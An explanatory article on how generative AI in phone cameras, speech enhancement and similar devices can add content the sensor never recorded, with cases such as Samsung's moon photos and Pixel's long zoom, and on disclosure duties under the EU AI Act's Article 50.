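# Disclosure duties when cameras and other devices use generative AI to alter what they record

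## How a device can add what its sensor did not record

Phones, cameras, scanners, microphones and hearing aids process what their sensors measure before anyone sees or hears the result. For most of the history of digital recording, they did this with arithmetic on the measurements, to fill small gaps, suppress noise and adjust colour. Manufacturers have recently added generative models, which are trained on large collections of pictures or speech and can produce new material that resembles them. A photograph can now contain detail that the lens never resolved. Disclosure duties are legal obligations to tell someone about such additions. The European Union's AI Act and a California statute both contain such duties, and general consumer law may supply others. Lawmakers, manufacturers and researchers disagree about which changes should trigger a duty, whom the maker should tell, and how.

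Here, "sensor data" means the measurements that a device's sensor makes before software processes them, and "recording" means the photo, video or sound file that the device delivers to its user. A camera's image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware and software that turn sensor data into a viewable picture. A generative alteration is a change in which a trained model supplies content that the sensor data do not determine. Engineers call such content hallucinated when it looks real but is, or may be, wrong.

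### From light to picture

A phone camera's sensor measures roughly 5 by 4 millimetres, against 36 by 24 in many professional cameras, and its small lens opening admits about a hundredth of the light. But the phone has perhaps a hundred times the computing power, which manufacturers use to compensate. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the process step by step.

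The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which turn light into electrical charge. Photodiodes measure brightness but not colour, so the manufacturer puts a tiny red, green or blue filter over each one. Each pixel therefore measures only one of the three colours that a finished picture needs. The image signal processor (ISP) estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, giving more weight to neighbours that look similar so that edges stay sharp. Because of this step, called demosaicing, two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are estimates.

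That footnote shows that inference has been part of digital photography all along, which supports the argument that generative processing is nothing new. But demosaicing estimates a pixel's missing red value, for example, from red values the sensor measured a pixel or two away, which are usually similar. The estimate can fail on fine patterns and leave coloured fringes, but it cannot produce a digit or an eye.

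Several other steps adjust what the sensor measured. The ISP subtracts the small signal the sensor produces even in darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where less light falls. White balance divides each colour channel by an estimate of the colour of the lighting. Colour tables then give the picture the manufacturer's preferred look, which some manufacturers vary by region. Tone mapping compresses the sensor's range of brightness, at least 1,024 levels, into the 256 or so of a typical image file. Noise reduction averages pixels that resemble each other, and removes real texture along with the noise if the manufacturer sets it too strong.

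Most phones also combine several frames into one photo. While the camera app is open, the phone keeps a rolling store of frames. When the user presses the shutter, it picks one as a base, aligns the others to it and merges them. In a still scene, averaging nine frames cuts random noise to a third. Google's HDR+ merges two to eight frames tile by tile, and relies more on the base frame wherever the others do not match it, for instance because somebody moved. Night modes collect frames after the shutter press, and each exposure can exceed 300 milliseconds. Some astrophotography modes gather light for more than four minutes in total. The resulting photo can show far more than the photographer saw, but it is made from light that reached the sensor.

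Merging frames can improve digital zoom only up to a point. Plain digital zoom crops the picture and enlarges what remains. Google's Super Res Zoom captures more detail by merging a burst of frames. The tremor of the user's hand shifts each frame by a fraction of a pixel, so the burst samples the scene at more points than a single frame could. The frames must line up to within half a pixel, which according to Delbracio and colleagues is difficult, if not impossible, in darker scenes or beyond about twofold magnification. To add detail beyond those limits, a manufacturer needs another source.

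### Why sharp pictures are less faithful

Enlarging a small picture has no single right answer, because many different sharp scenes would shrink to the same blurry image. Suppose a pixel on the edge of a distant digit is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A model trained to minimise squared pixel error will output 0.5, a mid-grey, because the error is then always 0.25. Outputting black or white would be right half the time and off by a full unit the other half, for an average error of 0.5. Across a whole picture, minimising the error this way produces an average of all the possible scenes, which looks blurred. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a paper from the University of Waterloo and Samsung's AI Center in Toronto, describes this as regression to the mean.

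Blur shows a viewer where the camera lacked information, but customers dislike it, so engineers train models with objectives other than pixel error alone. A perceptual loss compares the output with the true picture through features that a separate recognition network extracts, so grass with the right texture scores well even if every blade is in the wrong place. An adversarial loss uses a second network that learns to tell real photographs from the model's output, and penalises the model whenever that network succeeds. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures and, guided by the blurred photo, produces one of the many sharp pictures that would fit it. All these methods reward a model for producing definite detail, even where the input doesn't determine it. *Advocating Pixel-level Authentication of Camera-captured Images* (Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues) distinguishes them from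 training on pixel error alone, which can leave visual artefacts but gives the model no incentive to invent detail. According to the paper, perceptual and adversarial losses aim at a better-looking result "regardless of the underlying signal".

Better engineering can soften this conflict but cannot remove it. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) established that a restoration algorithm at the limit of what is attainable can look more natural only by accepting more average error, whichever measure of error one picks. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved a companion result about uncertainty. Let X be the true image and Y the degraded version that the camera has. They write N(X|Y) for the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known, measured as entropy power, which gauges how widely the candidate images spread. They write P for the permitted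 gap between the statistics of restored images and those of true ones, so that P = 0 means perfect realism. The lowest uncertainty in the error that any method can reach, U(P), then satisfies

U(P) ≥ η(P) · N(X|Y),

where η rises from 1, when realism does not matter, to 2 at perfect realism. In the simplest case, a single number with bell-curve noise, they solve for U(P) exactly:

U(P) = N(X|Y) · [1 + (P + 1 − √((P + 1)² − 1))²].

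Setting P = 0 gives 2N(X|Y), the same factor of two as for the black-or-white pixel.

The theorem concerns the spread of errors, not their importance, so a misplaced blade of grass and a wrong digit can count equally. But it does explain why the danger varies so much with shooting conditions. Doubling a very small uncertainty leaves it very small, so in good light and at short range a generative step can add little error. At long zoom, a distant sign may cover only a handful of pixels, and in the dark, noise can swamp the signal. The uncertainty, N(X|Y), is then large, and the model has to fill in the missing detail from what it learned in training.

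*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) singles out the same two operations. In its licence-plate example, generative zoom turned an R into an A and an M into an N, and left an 8 that looks like a B. In an enlarged face, the gaze, mouth and teeth changed. A QR code photographed in low light scanned before enhancement but not afterwards, although the picture looked better. The paper mainly presents a method for recovering the image as it was before generative processing, and it treats most hallucinated content in current cameras, such as sharper edges and extra texture, as benign. Its experiments use public research models, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens on people's phones.

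Saving the "raw" file, which careful photographers usually rely on, may not avoid this problem. Many phones merge a burst of shots to create that file, as Punnappurath and colleagues point out, and if the merging step uses a generative model, the raw file can contain hallucinated content too.

Manufacturers may also miss the problem in their own testing. For *Hallucination Score*, 11 people rated 276 pictures from three generative upscalers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored pictures in the same way, and its scores differed from the human average about as much as individual raters' did. On a larger test set, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the usual quality measures was 0.25 for pixel error, and 0.17 and 0.02 for LPIPS and DISTS, two standard measures of perceptual similarity. A camera team that tunes its software on these usual measures could release a product that invents a good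 deal of detail without noticing. On phone zoom, the paper concluded that current generative models "cannot be trusted to output acceptable details". Over a year later, *VHA* (2026) still lists the failure of existing measures to catch unsupported detail as an open problem, and proposes another test.

### Samsung's moon

The best-known consumer case began in March 2023, when a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested a Samsung Galaxy phone. According to MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight*, the user shrank a high-resolution image of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels, clipped the highlights so that bright areas lost their variation, and blurred the result. The user then displayed the image on a monitor and photographed it from across the room. The phone's picture showed craters and other surface detail that the image on the monitor did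 not contain.

Samsung denied pasting in a stored picture of the moon. "It does not apply any image overlaying to the photo," the company said in a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*. Samsung (2023) published a fuller account on 15 March. At 25x zoom and above, the phone combines more than ten frames. Its Scene Optimizer feature, which has recognised the moon since the Galaxy S21, detects it with a deep-learning model and darkens the sky around it. After merging the frames, the phone uses a "detail enhancement engine", also based on deep learning, to remove the remaining noise and bring out detail. The phone does not recognise the moon behind cloud, and users can switch Scene Optimizer off.

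Merging frames cannot explain the test result, because every frame of a blurred still image contains the same blur. The craters must have come from the enhancement model. Samsung's denial can still be literally true, because a network can carry the pattern of the lunar surface in its parameters without storing any photograph of it. Samsung said that the recognition model learned from many shapes and phases of the moon as seen from Earth, but did not say what the enhancement model learned from.

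The case is awkward because the added detail was probably correct for the real moon. The moon always turns nearly the same face to the Earth, so a model that has learned that face will seldom get it badly wrong. But the detail was false for what was in front of the lens, a smudge on a monitor. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether a photograph should accurately show its subject or what the camera was pointed at when it was taken. Samsung promised to improve Scene Optimizer so that it would less often confuse the real moon with an image of the moon. Such a change would keep the monitor test from revealing the added detail, but it would not change ordinary moon photos. A Samsung support page updated in April 2024 still described the feature, explained how it worked and showed how to turn it off.

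### Long zoom on the Pixel

Google went further in August 2025 with the Pixel 10 Pro, which extends a 5x optical zoom to 100x. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* introduces the feature as Pro Res Zoom and calls its software the first diffusion model to run in the Pixel camera. Diffusion models normally refine a picture over many passes, but Google's needs only one and runs on the phone in seconds. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* comes close to defining generative alteration when it describes how the software takes the few shapes and colours that are there and "fills in the rest of the missing information", producing details "that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture on its own".

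Google recommends the feature for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks. Early results outside those categories were mixed. Android Authority published a 100x shot of a passenger jet with very thin wings and an engine detached from one of them, and PhoneArena relayed a user's report of lettering unrelated to the original scene. These are anecdotes from the first weeks on sale and don't establish a failure rate. Google told Android Authority that it does not apply the diffusion model to people. This excludes faces, where a wrong detail could do the most personal harm, but not number plates or signs.

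The 2026 phones extend the same design. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced 120x zoom for the Pixel 11 Pro on 12 August. Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* explains that up to 30x, the phone merges a burst of frames and uses hand movement to gather real detail. Beyond 30x, it takes several frames and a generative model rebuilds the scene with "new, detail-rich pixels". A user who drags the zoom slider from 25x to 35x therefore switches from merging recorded detail to generating new detail. Other makers describe their software less exactly. Samsung's *How AI Enhances Resolution*, which covers the Galaxy S24 and newer models, refers to noise reduction and an "Object-aware Engine".

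### Words nobody spoke

Phones can also fill in missing sound. An internet call travels in small packets, and when some fail to arrive, the receiving phone has to cover the gap. In 2020 Google added a generative model to its calling app Duo to do this. Google Research's *Improving Audio Quality in Duo with WaveNetEQ* describes how the model runs on the phone and continues the speaker's voice by synthesising the missing sound wave. The model fills at most about 120 milliseconds and then fades to silence. That is long enough for a syllable at most, which limits how much a listener can mishear.

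Generative noise removal has no such natural limit, because it can resynthesise a whole sentence. *PASE* (Rong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two errors it makes under heavy noise. Linguistic hallucinations change the words, and acoustic hallucinations change the voice so that the speaker no longer sounds like the same person. Speech with either error can still sound fluent. In the *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025), a competition between systems that clean up speech, one entry occasionally produced spoken content that was not in the original, mostly where noise was strong. Listeners nevertheless preferred some generative entries to the best conventional one. They rated overall quality without hearing the clean original, so they had little chance of noticing a changed word in a natural-sounding voice. *AuraSE* (2026) still treats altered words and speaker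 identity as a weakness of every main family of generative methods.

Neural processing does not always add content that the sensor did not record. One Phonak hearing aid, which researchers used in *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening*, runs a network of 4.5 million parameters that its maker trained on 22 million sound samples. The network computes a mask over 64 frequencies to separate speech from noise. The mask may suppress a voice that the wearer wanted to hear, but any sound that gets through came from the microphone. The label "Contains AI" would be true of both this device and a generative one, so wearers could not use it to distinguish them.

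### The scanners that changed numbers

Devices silently altered what they recorded before any of these models existed. On 24 July 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, found that a Xerox office scanner had changed numbers on a building plan. The scan labelled one room as 14 square metres, although it was plainly larger than the neighbouring room, labelled as about 22. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel's account of the problem, also shows a cost table in which 65 had become 85. Text recognition was off, and the errors came from compression. To save space, the software cut each page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, stored one patch per group and reused it for the whole group. When it grouped a 6 with an 8 and kept the 8, the file showed a crisp 8 in place of the 6.

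The scanners used no generative process or trained model, so they fall outside the definition of generative alteration. The harm is the same kind as with the licence plate, because a reader who would double-check a blurred 6 has no reason to question a sharp 8 in its place. The fault had been present in hundreds of thousands of devices for eight years.

Xerox had disclosed character substitution in a notice in the administrator's settings panel and two more in a manual of about 300 pages, but the support staff Kriesel contacted had never heard of the problem. Xerox (2013) then told customers that substitution was unlikely with normal documents at factory settings, and promised a software patch to eliminate it. By that time Kriesel had reproduced the error at the recommended compression setting and at a higher resolution than the default, and the company had confirmed his result. In March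 2015 Germany's federal information security office barred the file format from archival use.

### Whom to tell, and by what means

At best, the notice in the Xerox manual reached whoever bought or administered the machine. Someone scanning a building plan would not have seen it, nor would the builder who received the scan. A disclosure duty has to specify who must be told, and there are four candidates.

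| Who | What the information is for | Means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer | Choosing a device and knowing what its advertised zoom or clarity consists of | Advertising, product pages, packaging, manuals |
| The person recording | Deciding whether to use the feature, retake the shot or keep the result | A notice on the screen at capture, an off switch, a before-and-after view |
| The later viewer or listener | Judging how far to rely on the recording | A visible label: a notice on or beside the file that a person can see or hear |
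| Software that reads the file | Sorting, checking or labelling recordings in bulk | A machine-readable mark: metadata or a watermark |

Informing the buyer, the photographer or the viewer does not inform the others. Samsung's off switch helps photographers who know it is there, but not a friend who receives the moon photo. Google's product pages describe generative zoom only to buyers who read them. The photographer and the viewer sometimes want different things as well. An owner may be happy with a redrawn deer, while an insurer examining a redrawn number plate has only the file as evidence.

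Marks that software reads can record more than whether a device used AI. Punnappurath and colleagues propose that the camera save a map of the pixels that a model may have hallucinated, which a viewing program could lay over the photo. A device can also attach a signed history of how it made the file, as Google's Pixel phones do with their photos. A platform or photo app can turn either into a visible label, but people will see the information only if it is still in the file when it arrives and the program that opens the file displays it.

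## The view that in-device processing needs no special disclosure

If a camera's own processing needed no special disclosure, labels, watermarks and signed histories would be mostly unnecessary. Executives at Samsung, Google and Apple have given reasons for thinking it needs none, usually in interviews about what a photograph is. All three companies still mark at least some of the pictures that users edit with generative tools. It is harder to decide what they should tell people when the phone automatically alters a picture while taking it.

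### What the makers call a photograph

Patrick Chomet, Samsung's head of customer experience, put this view bluntly in early 2024: "There is no real picture, full stop." He was answering his own question about whether a picture is real or all filters if AI has optimised the zoom, the focus and the scene. Recalling the dispute over Samsung's moon photos, he said in TechRadar's *‘There is no such thing as a real picture’* that a sensor only ever reproduces what is in front of it.

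The rest of the interview is more moderate. Chomet distinguished people who want to capture a moment as accurately as possible from those who want to make something new. Samsung uses AI to help the first group, for example by removing shadows and reflections. The second group can use its Generative Edit tool, which adds a watermark and changes the file's metadata because customers need "to distinguish between the real and the new". He also said the industry needs regulation.

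This scheme sorts pictures by what the user wanted, regardless of where their content came from. Someone who zooms in on a distant sign wants to capture it, so the picture would need no mark even if a model made up the lettering. Samsung has since made the two intentions harder to separate. Its *Coming Soon* (2026) describes mobile cameras as "moving beyond capture" and offers to restore the bite missing from a cake.

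Google's executives appeal to memory. Isaac Reynolds, who runs the Pixel camera team, said in Inverse's *“Beyond Physics.” How Google Pushes Phone Photography Past Its Limits* (2024): "Your memories are your reality. What's more real than your memory of it?" He described a shift, starting with the Pixel 6, from making images sharper and less noisy to recreating what people remember. One result is Best Take, which combines the smiling faces from several group shots into one photo. In Domus' *What is a photograph in the age of AI, according to Google* (2024), Michael Specht, a product manager for the Pixel camera, also spoke of capturing "memories and experiences".

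Jon McCormack, who is in charge of Apple's camera software, has the strictest definition of a photograph. In a 2024 statement, he called it "a personal celebration of something that really, actually happened". MacStories' *Apple’s Definition of a “Photo”* contrasted his statement with Samsung's "nihilistic" one. He repeated the idea in June 2026, when Apple announced generative editing for iOS 27. Chokkattu (2026) reported in *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers* that the new Extend tool, which adds space around a picture, works only once per photo, and that Apple's generative tools do not alter the main subject's face.

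Even so, when Chokkattu extended a photo of a friend at a table, the software added tables in the background, with people who had never been there. Della Huff, a product manager at Apple, replied that a rule against ever generating a background person would make the feature less useful. In another interview, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple explains the goal of iOS 27's new AI features in Photos*, McCormack said of pictures edited with these tools, "There was nothing that became fake about it." He evidently means that the central event took place. The permitted addition is also larger than it sounds. Chokkattu gives the limit as a 25 per cent expansion of the image, and 9to5Mac as up to 25 per cent on each side. The software generates a fifth of the finished picture if the original area grows by a quarter, and more than half if every side gains a quarter.

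The companies differ on how to handle a group photo in which one person blinked. Google will replace the closed eyes with open ones from another frame, on the grounds that people would like to remember the occasion that way. Apple's rule about faces prevents its new tools from generating open eyes on the main subject. Chomet's answer would depend on whether the user meant to record the scene or to make something new.

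### The case in four premises

Put together, the executives' remarks supply most of an argument against special disclosure:

1. Software constructs every digital photo.
2. No clean line separates the older kinds of processing from the new.
3. Buyers choose these phones for the result, and many of them want the memory more than the measurement.
4. A notice on nearly every picture would inform nobody.

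If all four hold, a special duty to disclose generative processing at capture would single out one technique among many, to benefit people who are already content with it. This argument is quite persuasive for a large share of everyday pictures. Current models mostly add texture and sharpen edges, and nobody is misled about anything important if a dog's fur in a photo is partly invented.

### What "constructed" leaves open

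Software constructs every digital photo, and demosaicing alone estimates two thirds of the colour values, but a photo can still be accurate or inaccurate. People construct maps too, and some maps show a river in the wrong place. Chomet himself relies on this difference, since customers could hardly need to distinguish the real from the new if nothing were real.

The source of the added detail matters more. Interpolation estimates a missing value from measurements of the same scene, while a generative model also draws on its training images, which show other scenes. Six Colors' *When your camera’s zoom is an AI illustration* (2025) quotes the writer John Scalzi, who says Google's long zoom makes up details "that seem reasonable to assume are there" instead of bringing out the ones that are.

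A defender could reply that interpolation also relies on an assumption. Engineers learned from other photographs that neighbouring pixels are usually alike. That is correct, so the difference is partly one of degree. But the assumption is weak, and applying it can blur a letter but not replace it with another.

In September 2026, Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode for the iPhone. In a passage quoted by Voorhees in *The iPhone 18 Pro Camera*, Apple acknowledged that modern cameras rely on sophisticated algorithms to produce a viewable picture, but promised an image that "accurately reflects what was captured by the iPhone’s camera sensor". That promise would be meaningless if "no picture is real" were true in any sense that mattered.

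### How much a blurred line proves

Reynolds gave the best-known version of the continuity argument in August 2025, when Google put a diffusion model into the Pixel 10 Pro's zoom. "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts," he told Johnson in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*. He said that phone cameras had long used algorithms to identify subjects and improve detail, and that engineers had always removed the unwanted side effects in later updates.

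Samsung's latest phones strengthen the argument. Its camera chief, Joshua Cho, said in MySmartPrice's *From Megapixels to Meaning* (2026) that with the Galaxy S26 "we have fully moved to AI-based image signal processing". He and the company described steadier exposure, more natural skin tones and smoother changes between light and dark. Little of this has to involve adding new content. Once trained networks do much of the ordinary processing, a law that applies whenever a phone "used AI" will cover harmless exposure control as well as invented lettering, and there may be no separate AI step for engineers to identify.

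Some cases are clear even though the boundary between processing an image and generating new content is blurred. Setting exposure adds no new content, while Google's generative zoom does. Google can also tell the two apart in practice. Its software starts the generative model only beyond a set magnification, works around any person it detects, and saves the result beside the original. A company that uses such rules to control when a model runs can also record when it ran.

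Reynolds' phrase about "different artifacts" also leaves out the difference that matters most to a viewer. Smears and jagged edges, like blur, are signs that the detail shouldn't be trusted. Reynolds told Johnson that a diffusion model is "pretty good at killing the artifacts", but when a model removes them, viewers lose those signs.

### What buyers want

The makers say they are following their customers' wishes. "We let the customers decide," Reynolds told Inverse, describing a ranked list of problems that Google draws from global research with many respondents. Google created Magic Eraser, which deletes unwanted people from the background, because people were sending their pictures to friends who knew Photoshop. Apple set its 25 per cent limit through "testing and research", according to McCormack. Neither man gave a sample size, the wording of a question or a percentage, so outsiders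 cannot tell what these users were asked or whether they knew which details a model had supplied.

More recent remarks from the same companies suggest that tastes are divided. In August, Reynolds said that the gap between what two random people want from a camera "is growing dramatically", and that more people want something "more authentic or traditional, by their definition" (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Google was then launching Camera Looks, which lets Pixel 11 owners choose how processed their pictures appear. Android Authority's *Pixel 11 takes on iPhone's Photographic Styles with Camera Looks* (2026) links the feature to a growing complaint about excessive processing. A softer style might satisfy those customers without changing how much content the phone generates, so the complaint is not quite a demand for disclosure.

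Samsung has come closer to reporting such a demand. Hollister's *AI deepfakes are a train wreck and Samsung’s selling tickets* reports that at a press session in February 2026, a journalist asked whether the company might make its AI watermark easier to remove, for example from a Christmas card. Drew Blackard, a senior vice president at Samsung America, said there was "enough concern from consumers around authenticity" for the watermark to stay for now. Samsung might allow removal if customers really wanted it and there were another way to deal with authenticity. Blackard also suggested that people may come to mind AI content less over time. His remark about concern carries some weight because the watermark is a nuisance to Samsung's own customers, but he too offered no figures.

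Reynolds' appeal to memory applies to fewer cases than he suggests. It works for a group photo or the colour of a sunset, because the photographer saw the scene and can judge whether the picture feels right. But nobody remembers the lettering on a sign that was too far away to read, so the model behind 100x zoom cannot be recreating a memory of it. People who receive a photo of an event they did not attend also have no memory to check it against. Inverse also worried that features such as Best Take could create false memories, in which case a picture's agreement with the owner's memory would eventually prove very little.

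Sales figures don't show consent either. Someone who doesn't know about a change hasn't agreed to it, and may keep using the product only because nothing looks wrong. Google has a stronger claim to consent because it advertises its generative zoom and leaves the owner the original for comparison, but only the owner has consented.

### YouTube's altered Shorts

A 2025 dispute over YouTube Shorts, the platform's short vertical videos, shows how people can react when they discover processing they had apparently accepted. Complaints that some clips looked AI-generated went back to June, according to Tubefilter (2025). The changes were small. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) described sharper wrinkles in clothes, smoother or more textured skin, and ears that sometimes warped.

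Rick Beato, a music presenter with more than five million subscribers, thought his hair looked strange in his recent videos. "It almost seemed like I was wearing makeup," he told the BBC, in remarks quoted by PPC Land. His fellow musician Rhett Shull then showed, in a video posted on 15 August, that the same clip looked different on YouTube and on Instagram. Shull was worried about his audience, saying that if he had come across the altered clip while scrolling, he would have thought it was AI-generated.

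YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, confirmed that the company was testing new processing on a limited number of Shorts. RouteNote's *YouTube has been quietly editing creators’ videos with AI* quotes him as writing, "No GenAI, no upscaling." *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* (Koskie, 2025) quotes the purpose, to "unblur, denoise and improve clarity", and points out that viewers knew no more about the processing than creators did. YouTube also promised creators an opt-out, according to the vendor blog OutlierKit. This would let creators protect their own clips, but would not tell viewers which other clips YouTube had altered.

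The creators' feeling that YouTube had intruded on their work applies only partly to phones. YouTube changed finished work that belonged to somebody else, while a phone maker processes a picture before it is finished, on a device the owner may have chosen for the look of its pictures.

How the creators found out does matter for phones, and it weakens the argument from satisfied customers. Shull had a second copy of the same clip to compare. Most phone owners have only the picture the phone gives them, so their silence is poor evidence that they know about the processing and approve of it. If Ritchie was right that YouTube used no generative AI, a duty limited to generative alteration would not have covered this case, although the creators plainly wanted to be told.

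### A notice on every picture

The worry about useless notices is the most practical part of the case, and arithmetic supports it. In information theory, a message received with probability p conveys −log₂(p) bits. The words "made with AI" would convey about 4.3 bits if 5 per cent of photos carried them, but only about 0.01 bits if 99 per cent did. With phones like the Galaxy S26, a label triggered by any use of AI would appear on nearly every photo, so it would be almost useless.

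That is a good objection to a broad disclosure trigger. A notice used only for pictures in which a model added new detail would appear less often and be more informative, at least while such pictures are a minority. They may not remain one if manufacturers start using generative models for everyday shots as well as long zoom.

Google has tried another remedy, which is to label every photo according to how the phone took it. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that the Pixel 10 camera attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photo. These are signed records of how a file was made, in a format set by an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A long-zoom shot gets the label "edited with AI tools", and a panorama gets a note that the phone merged several frames.

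Google covers ordinary photos too because it believes people tend to take unlabelled pictures for authentic once some others carry an AI label. Its camera chief calls generative AI "just a different algorithm", but the company still discloses its use to anyone who checks. The disclosure appears in a section of the "About" panel in Google Photos, where someone browsing a friend's pictures has little reason to look.

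## The view that generative changes should be labelled, and the laws built on it

Google records how a Pixel took each photo, but only people who look for that record see it. Labelling laws are written for viewers who have no reason to look. The view behind them is that anyone who adds invented content to a recording should say so, and that the company that made the system should at least mark the file. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains a detailed version of this rule, and China, India and South Korea have rules of their own.

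The argument for labelling starts from how people use photos. When a tenant photographs a damp wall or a courier photographs a parcel on a doorstep, the recipient treats the picture as a record of what was there. They can do this because the content of an ordinary photo depends on the scene in front of the lens, including things the photographer never noticed. A generative alteration breaks that dependence for some details but leaves the picture looking just as reliable, so the recipient can't tell which details to doubt. Whoever supplied the altered details knows which they are, or could find out, and so should tell the recipient.

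Someone who edits a picture afterwards could disclose the change themselves. But when a phone alters a picture as it is taken, the owner may have decided only when to press the shutter, while the maker decided when the model would run. The maker can also mark every file with a single software update, whereas millions of owners would each have to learn what their phones do and remember to mention it.

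The case for labelling does not assume that every invented detail does harm. A critic will say that labelling a photo of a dog because AI generated some of its fur only teaches people to ignore labels. Supporters can accept this and limit the duty to changes that matter, but they then need a test of what matters that a company can apply to pictures it will never see. Much of the difficulty in the European rules comes from that test.

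The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, state that Article 50 is meant to help people distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content and check where content came from. They list impersonation, deception, misinformation and fraud among the risks. The marking duty does not depend on intent, although most of these risks involve someone trying to deceive, which is not the case when a camera guesses at the letters on a sign. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

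### How Article 50 applies to a camera

Article 50(2) obliges providers of certain AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". A device maker has this duty if four conditions hold:

1. The device contains an AI system as the Act defines one. The Xerox scanners that swapped digits would probably not have qualified, because they used no trained model.
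2. The system can generate synthetic content or manipulate existing content. A picture that mixes recorded and generated material counts.
3. The content is audio, an image, video or text that people can perceive. Depth measurements that only another machine reads do not count.
4. No exception applies. The Act has exceptions for standard editing, for changes that are not substantial, and for systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

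A phone with generative zoom plainly meets the first three conditions, so its maker's duty depends on the exceptions.

The Act calls the maker the "provider", meaning a company that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A phone maker that buys the AI model for its camera from a supplier is therefore the provider of the finished system. It may use the supplier's marking technology but remains responsible for the result. A company can be a provider even if it is based outside the EU or gives the software away.

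A "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional activity. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deep fakes in a way that people can see or hear without a special tool, so a machine-readable mark alone is not enough.

The legal definition of "deep fake" covers much more than swapped faces. It includes realistic AI-generated or manipulated images, sound and video of people, objects, places, other living things or events if they would falsely appear authentic or truthful, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The European Commission excludes changes to insignificant details, such as adjusting the lighting or removing a passer-by from the background, where they have little effect on how a person judges the content's authenticity.

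Suppose a phone's zoom redraws the roof of a distant house and makes broken tiles look whole. If the owner's daughter sends the picture to relatives or posts it on social media, she has no duty to label it, because her use is purely personal. If an estate agent puts the same picture in an advertisement, the agency is a deployer and probably has to label it visibly for buyers. The Commission gives the similar example of a product image that makes the goods look better than they are. The employee who took the photo is not a separate deployer. A website that only hosts the advertisement is not a deployer, although the Commission encourages such sites to preserve marks and labels.

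The provider of an AI system has the same duty to mark images whether the system is used personally or professionally. In the Commission's example of a personal Christmas card containing deep fakes, the provider must mark the images, but the person who made the card need not label them. The personal exemption does not cover someone who regularly earns money from their pictures, as many influencers do.

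Exempting private people is sensible, since few of them could comply and enforcement would mean checking family photos. But the exemption leaves the daughter's relatives with only the machine-readable mark. Ball (2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, and argues that a provider can comply fully without helping people who receive a marked picture, because they cannot read the mark.

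The guidelines don't really resolve her concern. Article 50(5) requires clear information at the latest when a person is first exposed to the content. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when people "are willing to verify the origin" of an item and open a detection tool. Someone who never becomes suspicious never reaches that moment. The Commission says elsewhere that information hidden under layers of menus is not clear, and a mark that takes a separate tool to read is at least as easy to miss. Machine-readable marks work for people with a reason to check, such as journalists and insurers, and for platforms that choose to turn them into visible labels.

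### Dates, fines and supervisors

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, often called the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. That period has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) reported on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The delay did not cover deployers' duty to label deep fakes.

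The extra four months helped makers of older phones. Google announced the Pixel 11 on 12 August, so it could rely on the delay only if regulators treated the phone's camera software as a system already on the market. Nobody has to retroactively mark pictures a phone produced before 2 August.

A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit is higher once turnover passes €500 million, as it does at every large phone maker. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate.

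National market surveillance authorities will probably enforce the rules for most cameras. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* names them as enforcers, together with the Commission's AI Office for the systems it supervises. Under the amending law, the AI Office has exclusive competence over many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. A phone's narrow zoom model would normally stay with national authorities, while a photo editor on the same phone could go to the AI Office if it is built on the company's own general-purpose model.

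### Sensors, closed products and live sound

Several passages in the guidelines remove or lighten the duty for devices. Point 66 excludes "mere observations and recordings of data from physical or virtual environments" by robots and other AI-enabled sensors, but only if AI has not generated or manipulated the data. Its examples are smart meters, grid measurements and vehicle locations. The exclusion could cover a camera that uses AI only to decide where to focus, but not one that uses AI to redraw a sign, so it doesn't settle any disputed case.

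Point 86 concerns AI systems built into physical products. The European Commission accepts metadata alone, without a sturdier mark, if the product generates mainly instructive output in a closed environment, such as a car's navigation system, and the maker prevents that output from leaving the product. Phone cameras do not qualify because people take photos to keep and share them. A parking display that shows the driver an AI-completed view and stores nothing comes closer to qualifying.

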